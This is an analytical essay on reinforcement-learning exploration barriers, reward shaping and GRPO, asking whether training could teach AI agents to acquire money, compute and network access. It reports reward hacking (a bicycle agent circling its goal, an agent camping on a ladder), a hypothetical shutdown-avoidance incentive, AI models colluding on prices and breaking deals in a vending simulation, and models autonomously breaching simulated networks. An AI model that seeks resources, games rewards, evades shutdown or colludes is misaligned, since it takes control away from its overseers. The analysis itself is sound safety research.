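So far, the agent has lost no reward by starting the request. In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) tested a harder problem, the "Bidirectional Diabolical Combination Lock", in which the agent must lose some reward before it can gain any. The agent's first action takes it into one of two locks of length H. At each point in a lock, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end. Each correct move has a penalty of 1/H, while moving to a dead end has none. Completing one lock earns a reward of 5 and the other 2, but the agent can't know in advance which is which.

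In the six-step request, suppose each correct step loses the agent a sixth of a point and full success earns 5. For the agent that gets each step right 10% of the time, the gradient on the first step is now about −0.017. These penalties discourage the agent from starting about as strongly as partial credit encouraged it, and full success is so rare that its reward adds less than 0.00001 to the gradient.

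| Payoff | Gradient on first step, 10% per step | Gradient on first step, 70% per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for full success only | 0.0000009 | 0.035 |
| 1/6 for each completed step | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| −1/6 for each correct step, 5 for full success | −0.017 | 0.074 |

The stronger agent completes the request often enough to gain more reward than it loses. As with the two-part tool, starting is worthwhile only if the agent is likely enough to finish, and here the break-even point is a success rate of about 60% per step. At 10% per step, training pushes the agent towards getting the fifth and sixth steps right, but the agent reaches the fifth only once in 10,000 episodes.

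Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues compared three methods on locks of length 2, 5, 10 and 15, with 20 runs of each. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, found the larger reward in every run at length 2 and in none at the other lengths. A version with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states found it in 75%, 40%, 50% and 55% of runs, respectively. This version got past the penalties and reached the end of one lock, but its policy then became nearly fixed and it never went back to explore the other. Its failures at the longer lengths therefore mostly came from settling for a reward of 2 when 5 was available.

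The paper's method, PC-PG, found the larger reward in every run at every lock length. A random agent would get through a lock of length 15 about once in 10^15 attempts. PC-PG keeps its earlier policies, starts new attempts from the range of situations they reach, and adds a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones. This means it doesn't have to repeat the whole search each time, and it can still explore one lock after learning to open the other.

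PPO's failure at length 5 doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because random choices would open such a lock only once in 100,000 attempts even without them. Henaff (2019) comes closer to isolating this kind of effect in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*. He ran the same methods on two versions of a lock with four actions, one with no reward before the end and one with small rewards that favoured the dead ends.

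In the version with no early rewards, PPO never earned a reward on the longer locks, but PPO with a bonus for unfamiliar states eventually did. DQN, which could not get out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, also did well, although it often needed more samples than Henaff's method. On the longer locks in the version with misleading rewards, none of the three learned to keep going when giving up was rewarded.

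Henaff's method did find the strategy. It trains several models of the environment and seeks out situations where their predictions disagree. While exploring, it earned less than the other methods because it kept going despite the misleading rewards. An agent that always follows its best current estimate of reward would not give up that reward to explore.

Penalties can encourage exploration. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* proves that a Q-learning agent with no prior information can find a goal in a manageable time if every action carries a penalty. Earlier work had concluded that such a search takes exponentially long unless the learning method is augmented. The penalty lowers the agent's estimate for each action it tries, which makes untried actions look better by comparison. In the harder locks, the incentives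 are uneven and make the dead ends look better instead.

### Groups of answers with equal scores

Many current methods for training language models score answers relative to one another, and this can remove the learning signal altogether. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem. Each answer then gets an *advantage*, which takes the place of "reward − average reward" in the policy gradient rule. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give it as:

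advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant)

If every answer in a group scores 0, or every answer scores 1, each score equals the group average and every advantage is 0. If the pass rate (the share of sampled attempts that fully succeed) is p, the chance that a group of N answers contains both successes and failures is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

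For the six-step request with groups of eight attempts, the agent with a 10% chance of completing each step gets a useful group about once in 125,000 groups. For the agent with a 70% chance per step, 63% of groups are useful. Partial credit would make 57% of the weaker agent's groups useful, because in those groups some attempts would get past the first step and score higher than the rest.

*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards in a group are equal, the part of the gradient that comes from reward is zero, whatever the network's weights are. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one it started as. When every answer in a group fails, only this penalty drives the update, and it can only pull the model back towards the reference model.

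*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) focuses mainly on groups of answers that all fail, because the model has not yet produced any success to learn from.

Groups with equal scores can make up most of the training data. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on school mathematics problems with four answers per group. In one run, 69% of the 800 groups they logged had equal scores. Every answer was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in 14.5%.

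The average pass rate can hide how common this is. When Nie and colleagues sampled two answers per problem, the average pass rate was 32.5%. If every problem had been equally hard, 56% of the pairs would have had equal scores, but 90% did. The model got no correct answers on 57.5% of the problems and only correct answers on 22.5%. A training run can therefore have a reasonable average pass rate and still give the model nothing to learn from on the hardest problems.

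*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training. Relative performance was worse when a larger share of problems had no correct answers (correlation −0.86). The correlation alone doesn't show that the missing signal caused the poor performance, since a weaker model will also fail more problems completely.

Nie and colleagues provide better evidence of cause, because they changed the training method and kept the model and the problems the same. The untrained model answered 25.5% of the test problems correctly. Training with groups of four raised this to only 28.4%, while groups of eight raised it to 81.7%. When they replaced the group average with a fixed rule that gives each correct answer +1 and each wrong answer −1, even training with groups of four raised it to 73.8%.

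The fixed rule uses groups where every answer is wrong, but it does not remove the exploration barrier. The model learns one thing to avoid from a wrong answer, but not what to do instead. The average push under this rule is twice the gradient of the pass rate. For the software agent at 10% per step, that is still only 0.0000018 on the first step.

The gains also came mostly on problems the model could already solve some of the time. In a separate analysis, the fixed rule raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 11.9 percentage points, but raised the chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts by only 2.2 points.

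## How partial credit, easier tasks and value estimates help a learner get started

*Reward shaping* means adding reward for intermediate progress to speed up learning. A simple form is giving the software agent a sixth of its reward for each completed step of its request. However, an agent may collect the added reward and never do the task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances without ever arriving, because it earned reward whenever it moved closer and lost none when it moved away.

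### Money as a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every situation a score, its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for each move:

added reward = γ × potential of the next situation − potential of the present situation

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes a reward count for slightly less with each step of delay. They proved that adding this reward doesn't change which policies are optimal.

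Suppose the potential is 0.1 for every dollar the agent holds, and γ is 0.9. The agent starts with nothing, gets $3 on its first move, keeps the money on its second and spends it all on its third. The added rewards are:

- 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27 for getting the money
- 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.03 for keeping it
- 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 for spending it

Discounted back to the start, these come to 0.27 − 0.027 − 0.243 = 0. The same cancellation happens on any other route, because the agent gains each situation's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so only the potentials at the start and the end remain. Getting the money is therefore still worthwhile only if what it buys raises the original reward.

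An agent that ends the episode still holding money would keep the shaping reward it got for that money, so the designer would be rewarding it for hoarding. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the usual remedy is to set the potential of every final situation to zero, which takes back the shaping reward for whatever the agent still holds.

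The theorem holds because shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a situation by the same amount, as the proof in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) shows. That amount is the potential of the situation, and subtracting it from every action leaves the best action unchanged.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing more about the environment, any added reward without this form may make a worse policy come out best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares two common examples. An agent can't repeatedly collect a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone, but the bonus can still change which policy is best. A bonus at every step is more dangerous, because it can reward the agent for prolonging the episode instead of finishing. With money, the first kind would be a single bonus for acquiring the first $100,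 and the second would be a bonus at every step for having $100.

### The same bonus helps some learners and not others

The theorem concerns which policies are best, not how fast an agent finds one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit, because it can steer exploration away from useful situations.

Even a well-chosen potential may leave a policy gradient unchanged. Suppose the potential in the six-step request is one sixth for each completed step and zero once the request has ended, with no discounting. An agent that gets the first step right gains one sixth, then loses it when it fails the second. Its total reward for the episode is 0, the same as without shaping, so the gradient on the first step is still 0.0000009.

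Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved the general result in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that this kind of shaping leaves the average policy gradient update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. A derivation in *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows why. With no discounting, the shaped reward still to come from any point is the original reward still to come minus the present potential. Subtracting the potential is then like subtracting the average reward. The present potential is the same whichever action the agent takes next, and the action probabilities sum to 1, so its contribution to the update averages to zero.

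The partial credit that raised the gradient to 0.017 wasn't this safe kind of shaping, because the agent kept its sixths of credit after the request failed. The credit helped because it changed which behaviour earned reward.

Q-learning can use the safe kind of partial credit because it keeps a separate estimate for each action. When the agent completes the first step, it gains a sixth and raises its estimate for that choice. If it then fails at the second step, it loses the sixth and lowers its estimate for the wrong second choice. Its estimate for the first choice stays up as long as it still has untried options at the second step. A plain policy gradient counts the later loss against both choices.

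Wiewiora (2003) proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose value estimates start at the potentials. The bonus therefore gives the learner advance information. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the benefit varies with the initial value estimates and the ordinary rewards, and that shifting all the potentials can increase it. Bahrpeyma notes that such a shift should make no difference in the idealised theory.

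### How a final reward reaches the resources behind it

A designer who doesn't know which situations are promising can let the agent estimate how promising each one is. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which is about training models to write computer-checked proofs, describes using the true value of each situation as its potential. The value rises while a proof is free of errors and collapses at the first error, so each change in value is a local signal of progress. The paper offers this only as an ideal, since nobody knows the true values.

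An agent can learn approximate values from its own episodes. After each move, a common rule adjusts the estimate for the situation the agent has just left (ignoring discounting):

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Suppose the software agent starts the task, gets an extra hour, and then has a fully tested program, which passes and earns a reward of 1. All value estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

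| Successful episodes so far | Start | Has the extra hour | Has a tested program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Each success moves the credit back one situation. After two successes, getting the hour raises the agent's value estimate from 0 to 0.25. Although the hour itself still brings no reward, a training method that reinforces actions that raise the estimate will then make the agent more likely to get the hour, even in an episode that goes on to fail.

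Before the first success, though, every reward and every estimate is 0, so the rule changes nothing. A neural network usually starts with unequal estimates, but the differences are unrelated to success. Rare successes help only a little more. For the agent that gets each step of its request right 70% of the time, completing the first step raises the chance of finishing from 12% to 17%. For the agent that gets each step right 10% of the time, it raises the chance from one in a million to one in 100,000, a difference that would almost certainly not show up in an estimate based on a few thousand attempts.

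### From no solutions to nearly all of them

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested partial credit on problems that a language model had never solved. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language of their own, so no model could have seen solutions in its training text. In one family of problems, the program must accept the robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of these problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

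They trained the model with GRPO under three reward schemes:

- With reward only for programs that passed every test, the model made no progress. Every program scored 0.
- With reward for the share of tests passed, the model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 training steps. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
- With the share of tests as a warm-up, followed by reward only for a full pass, the pass rate stayed under 1% for about 450 more training steps. Then it rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

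The model may have been learning even during the long flat stretch. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 programs each, or 768 programs. Even if only one program in 10,000 passed every test, there would be a success about every 13 steps, and each success would make the next more likely, as in the six-step request. The pass rate can rise a hundredfold this way and still look like zero on a graph.

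The jump also appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model from another developer, and on a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. Reusing earlier successful programs made the jump come sooner, although the pass rate then rose more slowly. Showing the model which tests its program had failed also made the jump come sooner, but it made training less stable. A 100-step warm-up also made learning faster and steadier on problems the model could already solve occasionally.

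The warm-up did not always work. On a harder *Manufactoria* family, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a program that passed every test.

### Why partial credit can stall

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of plateau. In the simplest version of its model, training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its probability × (its reward − the average reward). An answer with a middling reward can then crowd out a better one that is much rarer.

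For example, suppose 20% of a model's programs pass half the tests, 0.1% pass them all and the rest pass none. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.101. The push on the half-right programs is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.101), or about 0.08, which is about 89 times the push on the fully right ones, 0.001 × (1 − 0.101), or about 0.0009.

Shang and colleagues proved that a policy gradient can stay near such middling answers for an arbitrarily long time, and that giving those answers a low reward, even though they are partly correct, can speed up learning. The proof assumes a single task, a simple kind of policy and exact gradients, but the result fits what Sun and colleagues saw when they removed the partial credit. It also suggests why the order mattered, since a low reward for partly correct programs helps only once the model produces some fully correct ones.

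In the six-step request, partial credit caused no such trap, because the first few correct steps are part of the complete request. Many half-right programs are not part of the full solution. A program that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which the robot should be accepted, but it contains none of the pattern matching. Similarly, an agent that gets credit for small amounts of computing time may become very good at filing short requests without getting any closer to taking over the administrator's account.

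### Easier graphs

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) used a task in which success again started at zero. The model receives a list of the links in a star-shaped graph and must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. In the hard version, ten branches leave the centre and each path has ten nodes. A model that chose a branch at random and followed it correctly would succeed one time in ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, so it evidently couldn't follow a branch reliably.

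They tried four training methods, and the model's success rate stayed at zero with all of them:

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, compares the scores of five answers to the same problem. All five were always 0.
- VinePPO gives separate credit to each reasoning step. It estimates the chance of success before and after the step by running three new attempts from each point. These attempts also failed, so the estimated change was always 0.
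- Rewarding Progress does much the same, but a different model, the *prover*, makes the new attempts. The standard prover failed every time too.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning aims for at least one correct answer among several, to encourage variety. Training became unstable and the model ended up repeating the same characters.

The model started with a success rate of about 20% on a small version of the task with three branches and paths of three nodes, and it learned the task with all four methods. Prakash and Buvanesh take this as evidence that their implementations worked. VinePPO needed fewer training steps than Dr. GRPO, so its step-by-step credit was useful once the model had some successes to base it on.

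Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Rewarding Progress better provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. For about half or more of the reasoning steps, these provers' success rate differed before and after the step. The model still learned nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repetition. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model being trained. A strong prover can finish from a position that the learner doesn't know how to use.

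Next they did not modify the reward, but made at least half of the training problems easier graphs. They trained the model with ordinary Dr. GRPO.

| Easier graphs in the training set | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
| --- | --- |
| 5 branches, paths of 5 nodes | Yes |
| 5 branches, paths of 2 nodes | No |
| 2 branches, paths of 5 nodes | No |
| All three kinds | Yes |

In the two failures, the model solved only the easy graphs. With only two branches, it learned to explore two and then commit to an answer, which is a poor strategy when there are ten. With paths of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of links and had no need to go back and try another branch.

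Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast. Before the pattern problems, they trained the model on one of two other *Manufactoria* families that were about equally difficult. One also involved matching patterns, and the model went on to solve nearly all the target problems. The other involved reading the tape as a binary number, and the model's pass rate on the target problems stayed low.

The six-step request shows why easier tasks can replace partial credit. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of requests with one, two, three, four, five and six steps, and each pays 1 for full success and 0 otherwise. If the shorter requests are the opening steps of the longest, the average reward is:

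(p₁ + p₁p₂ + … + p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆) / 6

This equals the average reward when each completed step of a single long request earns a sixth, so the gradient on the first step is the same 0.017. But if the shorter requests used different forms and approvers, they would add nothing to the gradient on the long request's steps. A varied set of ordinary tasks could therefore help an agent past an exploration barrier even if each has an all-or-nothing payoff, as long as the easy tasks use the behaviour that the hard ones need.

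### Credit within reach

Partial credit made training succeed on *Manufactoria*, while two methods for rewarding intermediate steps failed on the graphs, because the two studies gave credit for different things. Sun and colleagues rewarded passing individual tests, which some of the model's early programs already did. VinePPO and Rewarding Progress rewarded steps that raised the chance of complete success, but their estimates of that chance were zero before and after every step, so no step earned credit. Prakash and Buvanesh did not try the nearest equivalent to a test-by-test reward, such as rewarding each correct node in a path.

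Partial credit can therefore help only if the current policy sometimes earns it. In GRPO, some attempts must also earn more of it than others. Both conditions also apply to a reward for each hour of computing time, even if the reward rises smoothly with the hours.

The experiments with better provers suggest that partial credit must also reward steps the learner itself can build on. In those experiments, the model received credit for steps that a different model could build on. The harder *Manufactoria* family may be a related case, since the model earned some partial credit but never got from there to a complete solution.

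### Rewarded answers that don't improve

Even when a model produces a fully correct answer during training, it may not learn to solve the problem reliably. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied mathematics problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. They called a problem "unlearnable" if the model produced at least one correct answer to it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if the result was the same in all three runs.

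| Share of the hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 26% | 14% | 32% |
| Unlearnable | 30% | 17% | 22% |
| No correct answer in training | 24% | 47% | 38% |

Chen and colleagues tested whether correct answers to these problems were too rare for the model to learn from. They made every update on a problem use one correct answer and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier correct answers where necessary. The unlearnable problems still didn't improve, and progress on the learnable ones slowed. Neither sampling 64 answers per problem nor training the model to imitate correct solutions closed the gap. Loosening the usual limits on how far an update can move the model made no difference.

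GPT-5 also wrote similar problems, and smaller problems whose answers would lead readily to a solution of the original. The model being trained learned the smaller problems well, but this helped little with the originals. Rewarding the parts of a task was not enough to make the model put them together.

Their explanation is that the model often reached the right answer by bad reasoning. In one example, it had to find the volume of a region. It treated the region as a square, calculated an area of 256, multiplied by an eighth for no good reason and got 32, which was correct. Reinforcing this answer strengthens steps that would fail on almost any other problem. Consistent with this, the updates from correct answers to unlearnable problems pointed in directions that had little in common with the updates from other problems, so progress on those other problems didn't carry over.

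Chen and colleagues attribute both findings to flaws in how the model represents these problems, which reinforcement learning struggles to repair. More training on text before the reinforcement learning made the updates more alike, but that comparison measured only the updates, not whether the model could then learn the problems. The models were also small, the experiments covered only mathematics, and the 10% cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. With longer training, the model suddenly learned some of the problems classed as unlearnable, but its performance on new problems fell.

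This weakens the link between benefiting from resources at each step and learning a habit of acquiring them. If the software agent gets an extra hour, uses it badly and passes the tests by luck, the reward reinforces the bad use of the hour as well as the request. But unlike a long piece of mathematical reasoning, a request is a short action that the agent can repeat in almost any task, so it may learn to ask for the hour more easily than it learns to use it well.

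### When the means become the end

Rewarding an agent for acquiring resources can also lead it to keep acquiring them without using them. In an invented example, an agent waits 100 steps on average for a project, spends one step raising money for a reward of −1, and completes the project in one more step for a reward of 200. It then starts waiting again. Not counting any extra reward for resources, it averages 199/102, or about 1.95 per step. If it raised money forever instead, it would average −1, the worst possible result.

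To encourage the agent to raise money, the designer replaces the cost of 1 with a reward of 10. Completing projects now earns an average of 210/102, or about 2.06, per step, but raising money forever earns 10 per step, so the best policy never completes a project. The same would happen with any reward for raising money above about 1.98, which is less than 1% of the reward for the project.

Marklund and colleagues studied a three-state example with this structure, using a reward that mixes each state's true reward with its value. A state's value is the reward it is expected to lead to. They proved that however small the share of value in the mix, the policy that maximises the mixed reward gets the worst possible true reward, provided the reward for the final goal is large enough and the wait between chances to reach it is long enough.

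This is possible in an environment where the agent can't often reach the most rewarding situations but can return as often as it likes to a promising situation that gives less reward than average. Money and computing power seem to fit the second description well, since an agent can usually keep acquiring them without ever finishing the work they were for.

This can happen even if no designer deliberately rewards gathering resources. Many systems learn their reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. People tend to prefer the clip they expect to lead to more reward later, but the usual method treats their choices as based only on the reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that, if people compare single moves by the later reward they expect, the learned reward is the value of each situation plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues point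 to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

They also describe a hypothetical case that bears on power-seeking. If people want a system to shut itself down and reward it for each step towards doing so, the system may earn more by staying on and taking such steps forever. It would then avoid shutdown even though staying on served no further goal.

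A reward based on differences in potential would remove the incentive in all these cases. An agent that stays on the top rung collects γ × potential − potential at each step, which is zero or slightly negative if the potential is positive. But the same cancellation gives a plain policy gradient no extra help at the start. For a learner that uses one, partial credit strong enough to overcome an exploration barrier also changes what the agent gains by collecting resources.

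Sun and colleagues dealt with this by removing the partial credit after the warm-up. The reward then no longer favours the intermediate steps, but the agent may keep a habit it has already formed, such as raising money. Further training will make the habit less common if it lowers the agent's reward, but if it neither lowers the reward nor affects the final result, training will on average neither weaken nor strengthen it.

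## Money, compute, access and influence compared

The earlier examples used invented payoffs for dollars, hours and passwords, but researchers have partly measured the payoffs of several real resources. The same questions apply to each resource: whether an agent can get it in small amounts, whether a small amount helps with the task at hand, what it takes to get the first unit, whether having some makes it easier to get more, and where the thresholds lie.

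### Money

An agent can acquire money in arbitrarily small amounts, but money helps only if the task lets the agent buy something useful. If the software agent can rent computing time for $1 an hour, its payoff from money has the same shape as its payoff from hours of computing time. If nothing is for sale, earning money takes steps away from work on the program, so the agent's average reward falls with each dollar it earns. There is usually nothing to buy in a mathematics problem that ends in a single submitted answer.

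Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, built a test in which money does count toward the score. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an AI agent running a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers who may try to exploit it, and handles failed deliveries and refund demands. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. There is no pass mark, so each extra dollar raises the score.

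Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version of the vending simulation with competing machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the ordinary version. The conditions differ too much to judge the model's skill by comparing these figures, but returns evidently continue well past the first few thousand dollars.

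Andon Labs assigns profit as the goal, so a high balance is no evidence that an agent with some other goal would gather money. But money is also a means during the year, because the agent has to buy stock before it can sell any. If it could put all its money into stock every two weeks and get back $1.30 for each dollar spent, $500 would grow to about $459,000 in a year, more than seven times the estimate for strong play. A real vending machine has limited space and customers, so the compounding stops early and returns diminish.

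Buying stock lowers the agent's balance at first, but only the final balance counts. The purchase is therefore a loss only if the year ends before the goods sell or the supplier fails to deliver them.

The rules also set a bankruptcy threshold. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a short summary of the benchmark, the agent starts with $500, owes a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing 10 days of payments. A year of fees comes to $730, so an agent that sold nothing could pay for only 250 days and would go bankrupt soon afterwards. The dollars that keep the agent in business are therefore worth far more to it than their face value.

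Competition adds another threshold, because a price agreement between three sellers on one street raises their income only as long as enough of them keep to it, and a seller that breaks it can take the others' customers. In the version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Bostrom's caveat about competition from equally powerful agents applies here, since an agent's gain from a strategy depends on what the others do.

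### Compute

Among resources that are purely a means, computing power comes closest to having a measured payoff curve. *Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Researchers usually measure it by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. They allowed 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the tasks, while published evaluations often allow a tenth as much or less. The models could also submit a new answer after a wrong one. Larger token budgets substantially raised performance on cybersecurity tasks, research-level mathematics, work in a computer terminal and expert questions from many academic fields.

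McFadyen and colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models. *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's research, reports a gain of about 25% on software engineering tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The software agent can do this by rerunning its tests.

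Single tasks often have thresholds that these averages hide. About 8% of AISI's smaller cybersecurity tasks remained unsolved until the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. The tokens an agent needs tend to rise with the time a skilled human would need, so each increase in the budget lets the agent complete a few more tasks. A learner trained on a mixture of such tasks would therefore succeed gradually more often as its budget grew, as in the earlier example of tasks that need different numbers of hours, while a learner trained only on The Last Ones would get no full successes below 30 million tokens.

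Compute also has diminishing returns. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance rose with the logarithm of compute, without leveling off within the range tested. This means that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount. Suppose that amount is 25 percentage points. Going from 1 million tokens to 2 million then adds 7.5 points, while going from 9 million to 10 million adds only 1.1. If each extra million also reduced the agent's reward by the equivalent of 2 points, the agent would do best to stop at 5 million, even though more tokens would still improve its performance.

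*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) is a less favourable case for compute.

The AI agents in that study had to improve another model by training it. On school mathematics problems, roughly 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the remaining tokens, about 11 million, added only 2.1 points. On harder problems, extra tokens soon stopped helping because the agent used them on small variations of a strategy it had already chosen.

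Stronger models gain more from the same increase in compute. When AISI raised the budget on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models went from completing tasks that take humans roughly 2 hours to tasks that take 14, at an 80% success rate. One earlier model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. So the incentive to acquire compute is likely to grow as models improve, even if the tasks and the price of compute stay the same.

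All these curves show gross benefit, because the evaluators set the budgets and no agent had to spend steps or take risks to get a larger one. The software agent would have to subtract the effort of its request, which may be small for one short message and large if the request needs several approvals. Compute also doesn't compound by itself. Ten hours of it lead to an eleventh only if the agent can use them, for example, to earn money or make its software more efficient.

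Hardware can impose a much sharper threshold than a token budget. Suppose the agent wants to run a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. The parameters alone take up 2,000 gigabytes, enough to fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. With only 24 chips, the agent can't run the model in the ordinary way. It could compress each parameter to half a byte, which would lose some accuracy but reduce the requirement to 7 chips. It could also move parts of the model in and out of slower storage and run it very slowly. These workarounds lower or soften the threshold, but a single chip still brings the agent little closer to running the model.

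### Access

Access to a single system is close to all-or-nothing, like the password in the earlier examples. Reaching a valuable system may require several successes in sequence.

Counting the steps an agent completes gives very different results from counting full successes. Suppose a route works like the six-step request but has 32 steps, each with the same chance of success.

| Chance of success per step | Average steps completed | Full success |
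| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

An agent that improves from 80% to 90% success per step completes more than twice as many steps but still fails to finish about 97 of 100 attempts.

The Last Ones has 32 steps. In tests that AISI reported earlier in 2026, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI also charts the average number of steps each model completes as it uses more tokens, which shows progress even by models that never finish. In the simplified model above, success rates of 60% and 30% correspond to averages of about 25 and 18 steps, so one agent can finish twice as often as another while completing only about a third more steps. Real attempts don't follow this model exactly, because an agent can often retry a failed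 step. Only the evaluators had the step counts. As McFadyen and colleagues explain, the models received no signal of partial progress, so they learned only whether they had finished.

Results differed more sharply between models on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

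With a reward for full success alone, GRPO would have nothing to learn from either extreme.

The same difference in ability looks gradual across many targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges of varying difficulty (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The Zero Energy result, by contrast, was all or nothing. An agent that meets many systems, some of them poorly protected, could therefore gain access gradually as its ability improves, even though it either gets into each system or doesn't.

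Because GPT-6.2 Astra's runs vary in cost, a larger budget also raises its chance of gaining full access, even when the budget is too small to make success certain. Its best run on Zero Energy cost an estimated $50 and took 5.3 hours, while its median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. A $50 limit would have allowed at least one run to succeed, and a $168 limit would have let about half of the runs finish.

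The resources and risk involved in gaining initial access are much less clear. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a test in which AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. The results therefore don't reflect the risk of detection or the resources an outsider might need to reach that starting point. On a monitored network, defenders could respond to a failed first attempt by shutting the agent out altogether, so the first step could bring a loss. AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

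Breaking in was also the assigned goal, so the test doesn't measure how much access would help with some other task. That depends on what the agent gains at each stage. If the first account gives the software agent a faster machine, the agent benefits at once and may learn to complete that stage even if it never gets further. It gains nothing until the end if the account is useful only for reaching the next one. Access can compound, since one system may hold what the agent needs to reach another, and using a credential doesn't use it up. But the owner can revoke the credential, and the agent may then lose everything it reached that way.

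### Influence

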